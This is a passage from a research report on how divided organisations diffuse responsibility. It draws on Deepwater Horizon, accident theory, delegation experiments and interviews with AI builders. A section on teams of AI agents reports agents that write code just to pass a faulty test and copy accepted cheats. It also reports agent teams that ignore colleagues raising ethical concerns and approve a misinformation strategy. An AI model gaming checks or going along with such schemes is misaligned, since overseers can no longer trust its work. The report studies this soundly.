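The directors were judging a scandal that had happened under the board's oversight. *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* (Bloxham, 2017) argued that the directors had failed to get at its root causes. They did criticise the board, but mainly for acting too slowly and accepting vague plans. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed on legal advice, so the directors never heard her account, although they blamed her most.

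### Three companies on one oil well

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from a well under the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 workers. BP designed the well, Transocean owned and crewed the rig, and Halliburton pumped the cement meant to seal the bottom of the well. *The Macondo Well and the Blowout* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) attributed most of the mistakes to failures of management and communication within and between these companies.

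Halliburton's laboratory tested the cement twice in February and twice in April. The first three tests indicated that it would be unstable. Before the fourth, the staff changed how long they prepared the sample, and they got an arguably successful result, which may not have been ready until after the cement was in the well. Some of the results apparently never reached BP. Halliburton had modelled the job with 21 *centralisers*, which hold the pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly around it. BP used six without telling Halliburton, which found out when one of its engineers overheard a conversation on the rig.

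The crew then had to check the seal. In a *negative-pressure test*, workers bring the pressure in the well down to zero and watch whether it rises again, which would mean something is leaking in. The crew did this three times, and the pressure rose each time, finally to 1,400 pounds per square inch. A Transocean supervisor attributed this to a "bladder effect" of heavy fluid pressing on a valve. The crew repeated the test on another pipe, where the pressure stayed at zero, and never worked out why the two readings differed. At 8 p.m., less than two hours before the first explosion, BP's representatives on the rig declared the test a success.

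The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), a longer account by the commission's lawyers, states that everyone they spoke to about the bladder effect agreed that it does not exist. Two senior BP engineers were visiting the rig that day, but nobody asked them. When one of them later received an email explaining the theory, he replied with several lines of question marks.

Each group had part of the picture and relied on someone else for the rest:

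| Group | What it knew | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| BP's engineers on shore | The cement job was unusually difficult | Halliburton to raise problems, the crew to notice a leak |
| BP's representatives on the rig | The pressure readings | The experience of Transocean's crew |
| Transocean's crew | The pressure readings | A successful test as proof of a sound seal |
| Transocean's North Sea staff | A seal on another rig had passed the same test and then failed | Warnings that never reached the Deepwater Horizon crew |
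| Halliburton | The failed cement tests | BP to ask for what it needed |

A technician from another contractor described the general attitude: "Third party, we do what the company man requests." Halliburton's engineer said his firm did not recommend the test that might have revealed bad cement, and that nobody had asked him. The Independent's *Oil disaster inquiry probes 'systemic' failures* reported that Transocean later pointed to procedures written by BP's engineers, and that Halliburton said it had followed BP's directions.

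It was also unclear who had the final say inside BP. At the start of April the company had put engineering and operations under separate managers, so the lowest-ranking person in charge of both was now the head of drilling for the entire Gulf. Three days before the blowout, the operations leader for the well wrote to his superior, "What is my authority?" The superior replied that nothing had changed and that he or another manager would step in if engineering and operations could not agree.

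BP had release gates of a kind, in that outside experts had to review a well's design before drilling started. But no such review covered the drilling, and the formal process for approving changes applied only to the well's design, not to working procedures. The procedure for closing up the well changed repeatedly in the last eight days without a formal review. Almost every decision that the lawyers thought might have contributed to the blowout was made in this phase, after the last required review.

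Time pressure probably mattered, though the evidence is indirect. The rig cost BP about $533,000 a day, and the well was at least 38 days behind schedule. Seven of the nine risky decisions that the National Commission listed saved time. The commission could not say whether anyone had knowingly taken a greater risk to save money, and almost all the staff denied feeling any extra pressure.

Accepting the failed pressure test can reasonably be called an unintended action. Managers on shore said they would have insisted on more testing if anyone had called them, which the lawyers found self-serving but believable. The time-saving decisions are harder to classify because nobody established what BP's top leaders would have accepted. In *How the BP Commission Dropped the Ball* (Harvard Business Review, 2011), Ben Heineman complained that the commission had written almost nothing about the board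 and senior management. Three inquiries into a 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery had already found poor risk assessment and weak oversight by senior managers. If BP's leaders knew about such weaknesses and left them in place, they had accepted at least some of the risk.

### Whether good management can prevent such accidents

The commission thought better management would almost certainly have prevented the blowout, whereas the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have catastrophic accidents however well people manage them. *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, classifies systems by two properties. In a system with *complex interactions*, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. In a *tightly coupled* system, one step follows another so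 quickly or rigidly that nobody can pause or improvise.

A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a failure in one department seldom spreads to others. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers can predict how its parts will interact. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that several small faults in such a plant will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anybody understands them. He called these accidents *normal* because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

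He thinks reorganising will not help much because the two properties require opposite kinds of organisation. Operators need freedom to investigate a puzzling fault for themselves, but a fault that spreads in seconds requires central control and drilled obedience. Adding safety devices also has a drawback, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents. They spent long periods watching US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic controllers, and their work became known as *high-reliability research*. They found that the normal chain of command on a carrier governs routine work, but when aircraft are landing, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a very junior sailor can stop a landing. Several people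 watch each step, and crews train constantly. If they are right, Perrow's dilemma is less severe than it looks, because one organisation can switch between central and local control as conditions change.

However, the Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, and others may have had the same habits but worse luck. Carriers also have advantages that most companies lack. Crews repeat the same few operations thousands of times, and the Navy does not have to make a profit. Air traffic controllers can hold planes back when the airspace is crowded, so their system may not be as tightly coupled as Perrow's theory requires.

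The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the US nuclear arsenal because it seemed to strongly support the high-reliability view. The military had handled thousands of weapons for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion. If its records nevertheless revealed a history of close calls, that would support Perrow's theory.

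In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring fault turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. The next day, the Air Force launched a long-range missile from California in a test scheduled before the crisis. It had just fitted nuclear warheads to other missiles at the same base, and nobody had considered how the launch might look to the Soviet Union. In this report's terms, the launch was very likely an unintended action.

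Sagan found that safety measures, such as the alarm in Duluth, had caused some of the danger. He also found that units often played down their mistakes to protect themselves, so the rest of the military learned little from those mistakes. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the history better, though he admitted that the absence of any accidental detonation was impressive.

The test only weakly separates the two theories, because supporters of each can explain almost any record. A defender of the high-reliability view can say that the officer on the runway is the kind of backup that such organisations depend on, and La Porte and Rochlin protested that they had never claimed good organisation could make accidents impossible. Perrow's followers can say that a dangerous organisation with no disasters has not yet run for long enough, while high-reliability theorists can say that one that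 has had a disaster was never truly reliable. Sagan's evidence does refute a more common belief, that a long record without disaster proves an organisation safe.

Perrow did not regard Challenger as a normal accident, since engineers had predicted the failure and managers had overruled them. He thought Vaughan had blamed culture for what was really an exercise of power. The same objection applies to much of what happened at Wells Fargo, where regional managers told their superiors that the goals were too high. The shootdown over Iraq fits Perrow's theory best, because the parts of the operation interacted in a way that nobody involved could see.

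Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, apply normal accident theory to AI. They argue that severe incidents are inevitable over time in such complex systems and that checks before release may not catch every problem, so governments need ways to collect reports of later problems. They assume the theory without testing it, and they say little about coupling, which differs greatly between uses of AI. For example, OpenAI could restore an older version of ChatGPT in about a day, but nobody could undo its test agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

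### Hindsight and the missing successes

Investigators start from a disaster and work backwards, so they know which signals at the time turned out to matter. For example, two investigations of the Deepwater Horizon blowout disagreed about how clear the pressure readings had been. The National Commission wrote that the data "were not ambiguous". According to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012), the tests gave "inconclusive and confusing results". Both bodies think the crew was wrong to carry on, but the mistake is much easier to understand if the readings were confusing. Vaughan tried to avoid hindsight bias by reconstructing each decision at NASA from what people had written before the launch.

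Studying only disasters causes a worse problem, because it doesn't show how often managers make the same mistakes in projects that end well. Suppose that managers dismiss a warning before 90% of disasters, but also in 30% of projects that end well, and that one project in a thousand ends in disaster. Learning that a project's managers dismissed a warning then raises the estimated chance of disaster from 0.1% to only about 0.3%.

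Thiokol's engineers also made a version of this mistake. In the teleconference, they compared the temperatures of flights with O-ring damage and found damage on both warm and cold days. They left out the flights without damage, nearly all of which had taken place in warmer weather. Including those flights would have shown that damage was far more common in the cold. It had occurred on 3 of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or above and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below.

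The same warning signs also appeared where no disaster followed. Shuttles flew with scorched seals and returned safely. NASA also listed hundreds of other parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle, and most of them never failed. BP's drilling managers worried that late plans were causing trouble on other rigs, where no blowout occurred. Many oil companies routinely put off the cement check that BP skipped.

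The closest comparison is a December 2009 incident in the North Sea, when gas entered a well under another Transocean rig. As on the Deepwater Horizon, the crew had relied on a single barrier, tested it, declared the test a success and begun replacing heavy drilling fluid with seawater. The barrier failed, but this crew closed the well in time. The incident delayed work by about 11 days and cost more than £5 million. According to the *Chief Counsel's Report*, the relevant facts of the two incidents were the same. If so, the weaknesses in planning made an emergency possible, and whether anyone died depended on how quickly the crew noticed it.

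These objections limit what the investigations can prove about frequency. An inquiry with 35 million documents can show convincingly that a number failed to reach the board, or that a contractor kept a bad result to itself, but not how often companies with the same divisions avoid harm. That would require comparing companies, which investigators seldom try to do. Harvard Business Review suggested ExxonMobil for such a comparison. The company had tightened its safety management after its own large oil spill in 1989, and the commission linked none of the 79 losses of well control in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009 to it. But a fair comparison would also need to account for how many wells each company drilled and how difficult they were.

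## Statistical studies and experiments on divided organisations

Comparing whole companies is hard, but parts of one company's software can be compared with each other. Microsoft built Windows Vista from 3,404 *binaries*, the compiled program files that a computer runs. Some were largely one team's work, while several divisions had edited others, and all of them shipped in the same release. *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) used these differences to test whether a company's structure can predict which parts of its software will fail.

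### Which parts of Windows Vista failed

The researchers combined Microsoft's staff records with its log of code edits and described each file with eight measures. They illustrate the measures with an imaginary company of 100 people whose engineers edit one file 250 times. In the table, the file's owner is the lowest-ranking manager whose staff made more than three quarters of the edits.

| Measure | In the example | Warning sign if |
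|---|---|---|
| Engineers who edited the file and still work there | 32 | High |
| Engineers who edited it and have left | 0 | High |
| Number of edits | 250 | High |
| Owner's level below the heads of divisions | 2 | Low |
| Owner's staff as a share of their division | 7 of 30 | High |
| Share of edits from the owner's division | 200 of 250 | Low |
| Share of editing engineers who report to the owner | 5 of 32 | Low |
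| Divisions that made more than a tenth of the edits | 2 | High |

Nagappan and colleagues then counted each file's failures in the first six months after release, and called a file failure-prone if the count passed a statistical threshold. They used logistic regression to estimate the probability that a file was failure-prone from the eight measures. They fitted the model to a random two thirds of the files and tested it on the rest, repeating this 50 times. On average, 87% of the files it flagged were failure-prone, and it flagged 84% of all the failure-prone files.

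They also built models from the data that engineers more often use for this purpose. Over the whole of Vista, the organisational model did best on both counts:

| Model uses | Flagged files that were failure-prone | Failure-prone files caught |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Share of code that tests exercise | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
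| Amount and frequency of changes | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Dependencies between files | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

Knowing who had worked on a file predicted failures better than knowing how many bugs testers had found in it, but this doesn't show that Microsoft could have prevented failures by reorganising. Difficult or central code attracts engineers from many teams, and might fail just as often if one team wrote all of it. A file that keeps breaking during development also draws in people from elsewhere to repair it, in which case the faults led to the extra contributors. The number of edits is also in both the organisational model and the one based on code changes, so comparing them doesn't fully separate the effects of structure and code. To isolate the effect of structure, Microsoft would have had to assign files at random to one team or to several, which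 would be hard to do with a company's main product.

A follow-up study makes it less likely that separation causes bugs. *Does distributed development affect software quality?* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2009) compared Vista files whose engineers worked at the same site with files whose engineers worked at different sites. The difference in failures was negligible, and it shrank further when the researchers adjusted for the number of engineers on each file. Two of the researchers worked on both studies and the product was the same, so this isn't an independent replication. Still, it suggests that physical distance mattered less than how many people shared the work.

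Both studies are about ordinary software failures, which nobody at Microsoft had a reason to want. A team at an AI developer can gain from a change that makes a model more popular but less safe, and a study of crashes can't measure how often that happens.

### Injuries in contractor-run coal mines

Contractors often have different incentives from the company that hires them, and coal mining offers a way to measure the effect. A raw comparison of accident rates would be misleading if companies gave contractors the most dangerous jobs. Even the raw comparison is difficult in US coal mining, because the federal safety database does not record which mines contractors worked their hours at (Pappas and Mark, 2011, *A Deeper Look at Contractor Injuries in Underground Coal Mines*).

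*The Impact of Contract Operations on Safety in Underground Coal Mines* avoids part of this problem by comparing whole mines in Kentucky. Some were run by their owners and some by contractors, but workers in both groups were digging coal underground. The study covers 1999 to 2013 and adjusts for the recorded characteristics of each mine and of the company that controlled it. After these adjustments, among mines with the equivalent of 15 or fewer full-time workers, those run by contractors had 57% more reported traumatic injuries per hour worked.

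The adjustment can only account for factors in the records. If owners kept the easiest coal for themselves and gave contractors the thin or unstable seams, some of the 57% gap is due to the rock. The true gap could also be larger, because a small contractor that fears losing its contract may report fewer of its injuries.

Buessing and Weil (2013), in *Impact of contracting on occupational injuries and fatalities in underground coal mining*, propose a reason for such a gap. Contractors usually extract coal for a specified price, often with equipment leased from the mine's operator, and Buessing and Weil expected these incentives to increase injuries. This is the multitask problem again, because contractors are paid for the coal they extract and not for taking care. A contractor that sells training environments to an AI developer at a fixed price per task is in a similar position. The problem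 is worse in its case because a badly built environment harms the developer's model, whereas a careless mining firm injures its own workers, whom it sees every day.

### Delegation and blame in the laboratory

Records of files and injuries don't show why a manager hands an unpleasant decision to someone else. In Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority, managers delegate because the subunit knows more. Experimenters can remove that difference in knowledge and see whether people still delegate.

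Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which some participants repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, while others hired agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing. The person hiring can feel less responsible, and the agent can feel that they are only following orders. Repeated hiring may add to this, because people can end up hiring whichever agent shares least without asking anyone to be selfish. Similarly, a company that keeps renewing the contract of its fastest supplier could get careless work without asking for it.

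In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured how much blame people escape by delegating a decision. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, each with 20 points to divide, at about $2.40 a point. Player A could choose a fair division of 5 points each, choose an unfair one that gave 9 points each to A and B and 1 point each to the other two, or leave the choice to B. B had no better information than A and gained just as much from the unfair division. One of the two players who stood to lose from the unfair division could then pay a point to take up to seven points away from the other players.

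A lost an average of 4.27 points after choosing the unfair division directly, but only 1.31 after delegating the choice to a B who then chose unfairly. In that case B lost 3.96. Delegating was therefore A's most profitable option, with an expected 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair division and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one directly. Players in A's role seem to have understood this, since 56% of them delegated when they could be punished and only 17% when they could not.

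Further versions of the experiment tested how far this protection went:

- If A could delegate only to a die, A lost 2.98 points when the die came up unfair. Another person took more of the blame than chance did.
- If A could not choose the unfair division directly, then the only thing delegating could add was the possibility that B would. A still lost just 1.53 points.
- Over ten rounds with changing groups, the pattern of punishment stayed the same, while delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

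This matters for deciding whether an action was unintended. An executive who sets a hard deadline and leaves the safety trade-off to a team may sincerely trust the team's judgement, or may be hoping for a result they would rather not order. In the second case, the leader would have approved the action had they known the facts, so it fails the second test even if the leader looks surprised afterwards. The students punished A lightly even though they could see every move, and outsiders judging a company see far less.

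People may also share a decision, as members of a release committee do, instead of handing it on. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) gave 124 people, mostly students, a choice between saving a mouse and receiving €10 for its death. Another 128 made the choice in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Everyone who chose the money received €10, and if even one person did, all eight mice died. The mice were healthy surplus animals that a laboratory would have gassed anyway, but participants learned this only afterwards.

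A significantly larger share of people took the money in groups than alone, and every mouse in the group condition died. Probability explains much of the death toll. If each person had a one-in-two chance of refusing, all eight would refuse, and so save the mice, in only one group in 256. But the rule also changed what people chose. The less likely people thought it was that their own refusal would save the mice, the more likely they were to take the money.

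Falk and colleagues found the same effect when people chose between taking €10 for themselves and a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Participants who repeated the experiment became more selfish in groups but not when deciding alone. When members of a group took turns deciding, hardly anyone chose the donation after learning that someone before them had taken the money.

The unilateralist's curse comes from honest errors of judgement. These results add a second danger, that people may stop acting on their own judgement once they expect someone else to go ahead. A reviewer who thinks a model will launch whatever they say has the same excuse for not objecting. They are also right to expect less blame. In *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations* (Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues, 2022), 1,002 people judged deaths caused by a group or an individual. They assigned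 less punishment to each member of a group than to a person acting alone, even for accidental deaths.

I would not carry the percentages from any of these experiments into a company.

The stakes were small, the participants were strangers, and they knew exactly what harm each choice would do. Staff at an AI developer usually face a harm that may never happen, and they have careers and colleagues to consider, which could make them more careful or less willing to object.

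### Teams of AI agents

AI agents, models that can take actions such as editing files and running programs, now do much of the work inside AI developers, so studying how agents behave in groups is partly a way of studying the developers themselves. Experiments on agents can also be better controlled than experiments on staff, because a researcher can run the same model hundreds of times and change only one sentence of the prompt. But agents are poor substitutes for people. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, whereas colleagues differ, and an agent has no job to lose and no memory of its last project unless someone supplies one. Results from agents can suggest what to look for among staff, but they are weak evidence that staff behave the same way.

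*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents, all running the same model, on 12 tasks. In ten, the agents acted as business consultants. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US agencies had penalised companies, such as a bank that increased its profits through discriminatory lending. In the other two, the agents wrote software, such as a program that recommended news articles from a collection in which the false stories attracted more readers.

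With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics, which the researchers scored mainly against Anthropic's published principles for its models. Human raters also scored the teams lower on ethics, giving their consulting proposals an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals. Single agents refused more of the tasks, but refusals accounted for only about a fifth of the gap in the automatic ethics scores.

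The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, a managing agent split up each task, and agents with narrow jobs, such as web searches or financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole task. Second, some agents with broader roles raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the concerns and then left those agents off later emails. Review did not help much either. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent approved the proposal even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

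Shen and colleagues also tested 90 consultancy structures, with 3 to 16 agents and various hierarchies, and found that the structure made little difference to the ethics gap, but changing the model made more. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in the consulting tasks fell from 0.48 to 0.05, but in the news task it stayed at 0.14. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, in one case because the single agents also scored badly. These models all date from 2025, so the size of the gap today is uncertain.

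*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used newer models to study how cheating spreads. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The agents had instructions not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to report a task they could not complete. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

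When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence telling the teams that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents were given the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given the sentence. The first cheating therefore came from how people had described the approval rule. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated.

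A cheat in the record could spread because it showed agents that cheating was allowed or because it showed them how to cheat, and both seem to matter. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, which supports the first explanation. But 68% is still high, and in another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. Rejecting bad work may not be enough if other agents at the developer can still read it.

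Warnings worked much better before a cheat was approved than after. When the record did not label the cheat, 20% of agents cheated after an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated after the same warning. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Vaid also placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. The habit did not carry over to the next problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. It lasted longer within a single conversation, where 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those who had not. The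 figure fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Small trials may not predict what larger groups of models do. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction between models can magnify or even reverse individual models' preferences, and that these effects do not grow in proportion to group size.

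The choice of model can matter even more. Claude Opus 5.5 was shown the same accepted cheats as the OpenAI models and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This result may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

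## Interviews and surveys of people who build AI

Five studies published between 2020 and 2023 asked company staff how they divide the work and what happens when one of them notices a problem. The studies had 176 participants in all, most of whom worked on more specialised systems than the general-purpose models of *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable AI. Researchers cannot rerun a company with a single change, as Vaid could rerun a team of agents with one sentence changed.

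### Work that earns no promotion

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, held video interviews with 53 people who built AI for uses such as diagnosing cancer, catching poachers and assessing loans. Twenty-three lived in India or worked mainly on projects there, 16 in the US, and 14 in East or West Africa. The researchers looked for *data cascades*, their term for a fault in the data that causes further trouble later, often after the model is in use. They found at least one in the accounts of 92% of participants, and two or more in 45.3%. In one wildlife project, data collectors forgot to reset a GPS app, so it logged positions every hour instead of every five minutes, which made the data useless.

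Participants blamed much of this on rewards. New models brought publications and jobs, while few employers noticed when someone improved a dataset. The multitask model predicts this, because the field has standard scores for how well a model fits its data but none for how accurately the data represent the world. Conflicting rewards, mostly between developers and the people who gathered data for them, caused cascades for 32.1% of the sample. This included 8 of the 14 participants in Africa but only 2 of the 16 in the US, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

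Staff who look for harm in AI products have described a similar problem. In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the US, for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). All did some *responsible AI* work, such as checking whether a product treats some groups of people unfairly. Eleven did this work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and some of them could not work out how to mention it in their performance reviews. In several cases a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had used their own time to investigate possible bias in models that were about to go live.

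Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found that company rewards worked against paid ethics staff too. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom had worked on AI ethics at technology and consulting companies with about 6,000 or more employees. These companies judged teams on measures such as revenue and monthly users, so people advanced by meeting launch dates and raising those numbers. One participant had interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. His team had to show that leaving a harmful feature unrestricted would cost the company more than restricting it, and he never saw anyone produce evidence that strong. On the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers similarly had to prove that launching was unsafe, when the usual requirement was to prove that it was safe.

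### Objections that come too late

Ali and colleagues found that few of the ethics staff they studied met open hostility, and that engineers and product managers mostly agreed with them but ran out of time. Product teams often asked for an ethics review after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when any serious change would have meant missing a deadline senior managers had set. Ethics staff had better experiences when a team consulted them at the design stage, because their suggestions could still influence what the team built.

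They also had no power to insist on changes. They depended on persuasion and friendly managers, so the same concern might change one product but not another. Frequent reorganisations made this harder by breaking up the relationships they relied on. The intern had three bosses in three months. Another participant left a company where he had started the ethics work. He expected to have to tell a team to cancel a launch one day, and he would have had no protection if he did.

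Concerns raised in one part of a company also failed to reach other parts. A director at a large technology company told the researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems rarely came up, because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly and publicly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias. The director may have known this and preferred not to discuss it, but it is also plausible that he did not know. The researchers asked ten product managers they knew at big technology firms about responsible AI teams, and of the six who replied, only one had heard of such a team at their own company. Managers who do not know about such a team cannot ask it for a review, although six acquaintances are too few to estimate how common this is.

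Some objections were hard for even a willing team to act on. When ethics staff showed engineers how to measure a model's fairness, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no clear answer. A product manager could fairly complain that a reviewer is asking for an open-ended delay if they arrive a week before launch and cannot say what would be good enough. Only four of Ali and colleagues' 25 participants worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics, so the study includes little of that perspective.

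Rakova and colleagues raised the problem at a machine-learning conference workshop, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, to be able to stop a system, and wanted no other consideration to override that decision. The people who proposed this already cared about the subject, and nobody tested the idea. A company with that many vetoes would also block many good releases, as the five-team example showed.

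A veto doesn't help someone who is afraid to speak up. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the management scholar Amy Edmondson said that oppressive hierarchies, fear of looking incompetent and fear of seeming negative keep people quiet about safety. Another speaker, Cristina Banks, warned that rewarding people for having no accidents can teach them not to report any. Both drew on research into workplaces in general.

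A minority of companies had already changed their procedures. A few participants in Ali and colleagues' study described compulsory assessments at the start of a project and a committee that had to approve any sensitive use, and most of them liked this arrangement. Rakova and colleagues also heard of internal review boards and regular ways to raise problems with management. Neither study measured whether these companies released fewer harmful products.

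### Responsibility that ends at the team's edge

In the cases so far, somebody had noticed a problem, but a harm can also go unnoticed because each team thinks that looking for it is another team's job. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021), Nahar, Lewis and colleagues interviewed 45 people at 28 organisations about the hand-off between data scientists, who train a model, and software engineers, who build the product around it. Where they could, they spoke separately to people in different roles at the same organisation.

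Several model teams said their job ended once they had delivered a model and tested its accuracy. At several organisations the product team had no plan for testing the finished system either, and some companies left this to a testing department that had never dealt with machine learning. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any data on how their product behaved in use. Model teams seldom tested for qualities nobody had requested, and just two participants on these teams said they had received a fairness requirement.

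The software teams relied on one another much as BP, Transocean and Halliburton had, but with an added difficulty, because a model can pass its own tests and still fail inside the product. At one organisation, the two teams had made different assumptions about what information the model would receive and discovered this only late in the project, after a long exchange about why the parts did not fit together.

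For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. Many accepted that AI could do harm, but saw the harm as a matter for whoever worked on the system before or after them. Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to the way engineers write software. Programmers divide a large system into *modules*, self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing how they work inside, and many of the engineers thought about responsibility in the same way.

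A university researcher who had devised a general way to improve models said his only worry about its use was the kind of abuse possible with any machine learning. An engineer who built translation demos from existing components said his team did not take full responsibility for the underlying software and that final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. A technical lead at a firm that made virtual-reality software for defence companies was glad to have programme managers as a buffer between him and the users.

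These engineers are partly right, because someone who fits a camera system to a particular power plant knows far more about how people will use it than the programmer who wrote the original code. Problems arise when the installer needs to know something that only the programmer knows, such as which faces the system tends to misread, and each assumes the other has dealt with it. But the three engineers worked on different products, and Widder and Nafus did not follow any one system from start to finish. Their interviews are therefore good evidence of what engineers believe about responsibility, but weaker evidence that everyone missed a particular harm. Later papers, including *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, repeat the finding, but the repetition adds no evidence to the original 27 interviews.

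Some engineers did act when they could see how a client would use their work. One watched a client's footage of garment workers who worked from six in the morning to nine at night, and realised the system her team was building would mark them as idle when they took a break. The team gave the project low priority until the client went away. This probably spared the workers some harm, but the team also quietly overrode its employer. At another company, the leaders cancelled two large contracts for ethical reasons, and an engineer on the team learned of it from an announcement. He agreed with the decision but would have liked a chance to take part in it.

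### Contractors who do not know what the work is for

Six of the organisations in Nahar and colleagues' study paid outside firms to collect or label data, often giving them spoken instructions. One participant admitted that the people collecting the data did not always get an overview of the project, and did not always understand it when they did. At another organisation, several labelling firms worked from the same unclear specification and disagreed widely about the labels.

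Sambasivan and colleagues found the same ignorance among nurses, farmers and wildlife patrollers, who often gathered data on top of their normal jobs and without adequate pay. One health worker in India, who earned 3,000 rupees a month, had stopped trying because good data had never raised her salary. Other field workers reportedly made data up. On one medical project, between a quarter and a third of the recordings were under ten minutes long, too short for the analysis, and the developers had to explain to the doctors why length mattered.

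Money alone did not solve this, since high payments sometimes led people to collect too much of one kind of data. Explanation and feedback looked more promising. One healthcare team showed its collectors the quality of their data as they worked and reported that the data improved, although the team made no controlled comparison.

Some teams also left safety paperwork to contractors. Engineers in Widder and Nafus's study disliked writing *model cards*, short documents that state a model's purpose and known limits, and one team had a contractor write its first one. A contractor on another team resented having to finish ethics tasks that permanent staff had left undone. A contractor who is new to a model may not know its weaknesses, so a company can complete all the forms and still leave out what its own engineers know.

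This pattern has the most direct support from frontier AI development. Barber and Denain heard much the same about the firms that sell training environments. Developers may deliberately withhold some information from these firms, because a seller may also supply their rivals. A hospital project does not have this reason for silence, and for a frontier developer, better communication would carry a commercial cost.

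### Who did not take part

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many refused because they had signed confidentiality agreements or because company lawyers had advised against it, and four of those interviewed would not let the researchers record them. These refusals could bias the results in either direction. People with a grievance may be keener to talk, which would make companies look worse than they are, but those who know of the most serious failures may have the most to lose by describing them. Rakova and colleagues, like Widder and Nafus, found some participants through earlier ones, who may have recommended people who thought as they did.

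People also tend to blame problems on other departments. Data scientists complained about the data that product teams gave them, and software engineers complained about the data scientists' code. Nahar and colleagues tried to interview people on both sides, but at several organisations they could interview only one person, and they spoke to few managers and no clients. They sent a draft of their findings to all the participants, and the ten who commented broadly agreed with it. Their agreement makes it less likely that the researchers misunderstood them, but participants can all be wrong about why a project failed.

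None of the five studies measured whether the problems people described led to worse products. Sambasivan and colleagues' 92% is the share of participants who remembered a data cascade, not the share of projects that had one. Only four of the 53 participants reported no cascade, which is too few for a useful comparison group. The studies provide much stronger evidence that these patterns exist in many organisations than they do about how often the patterns cause harm.

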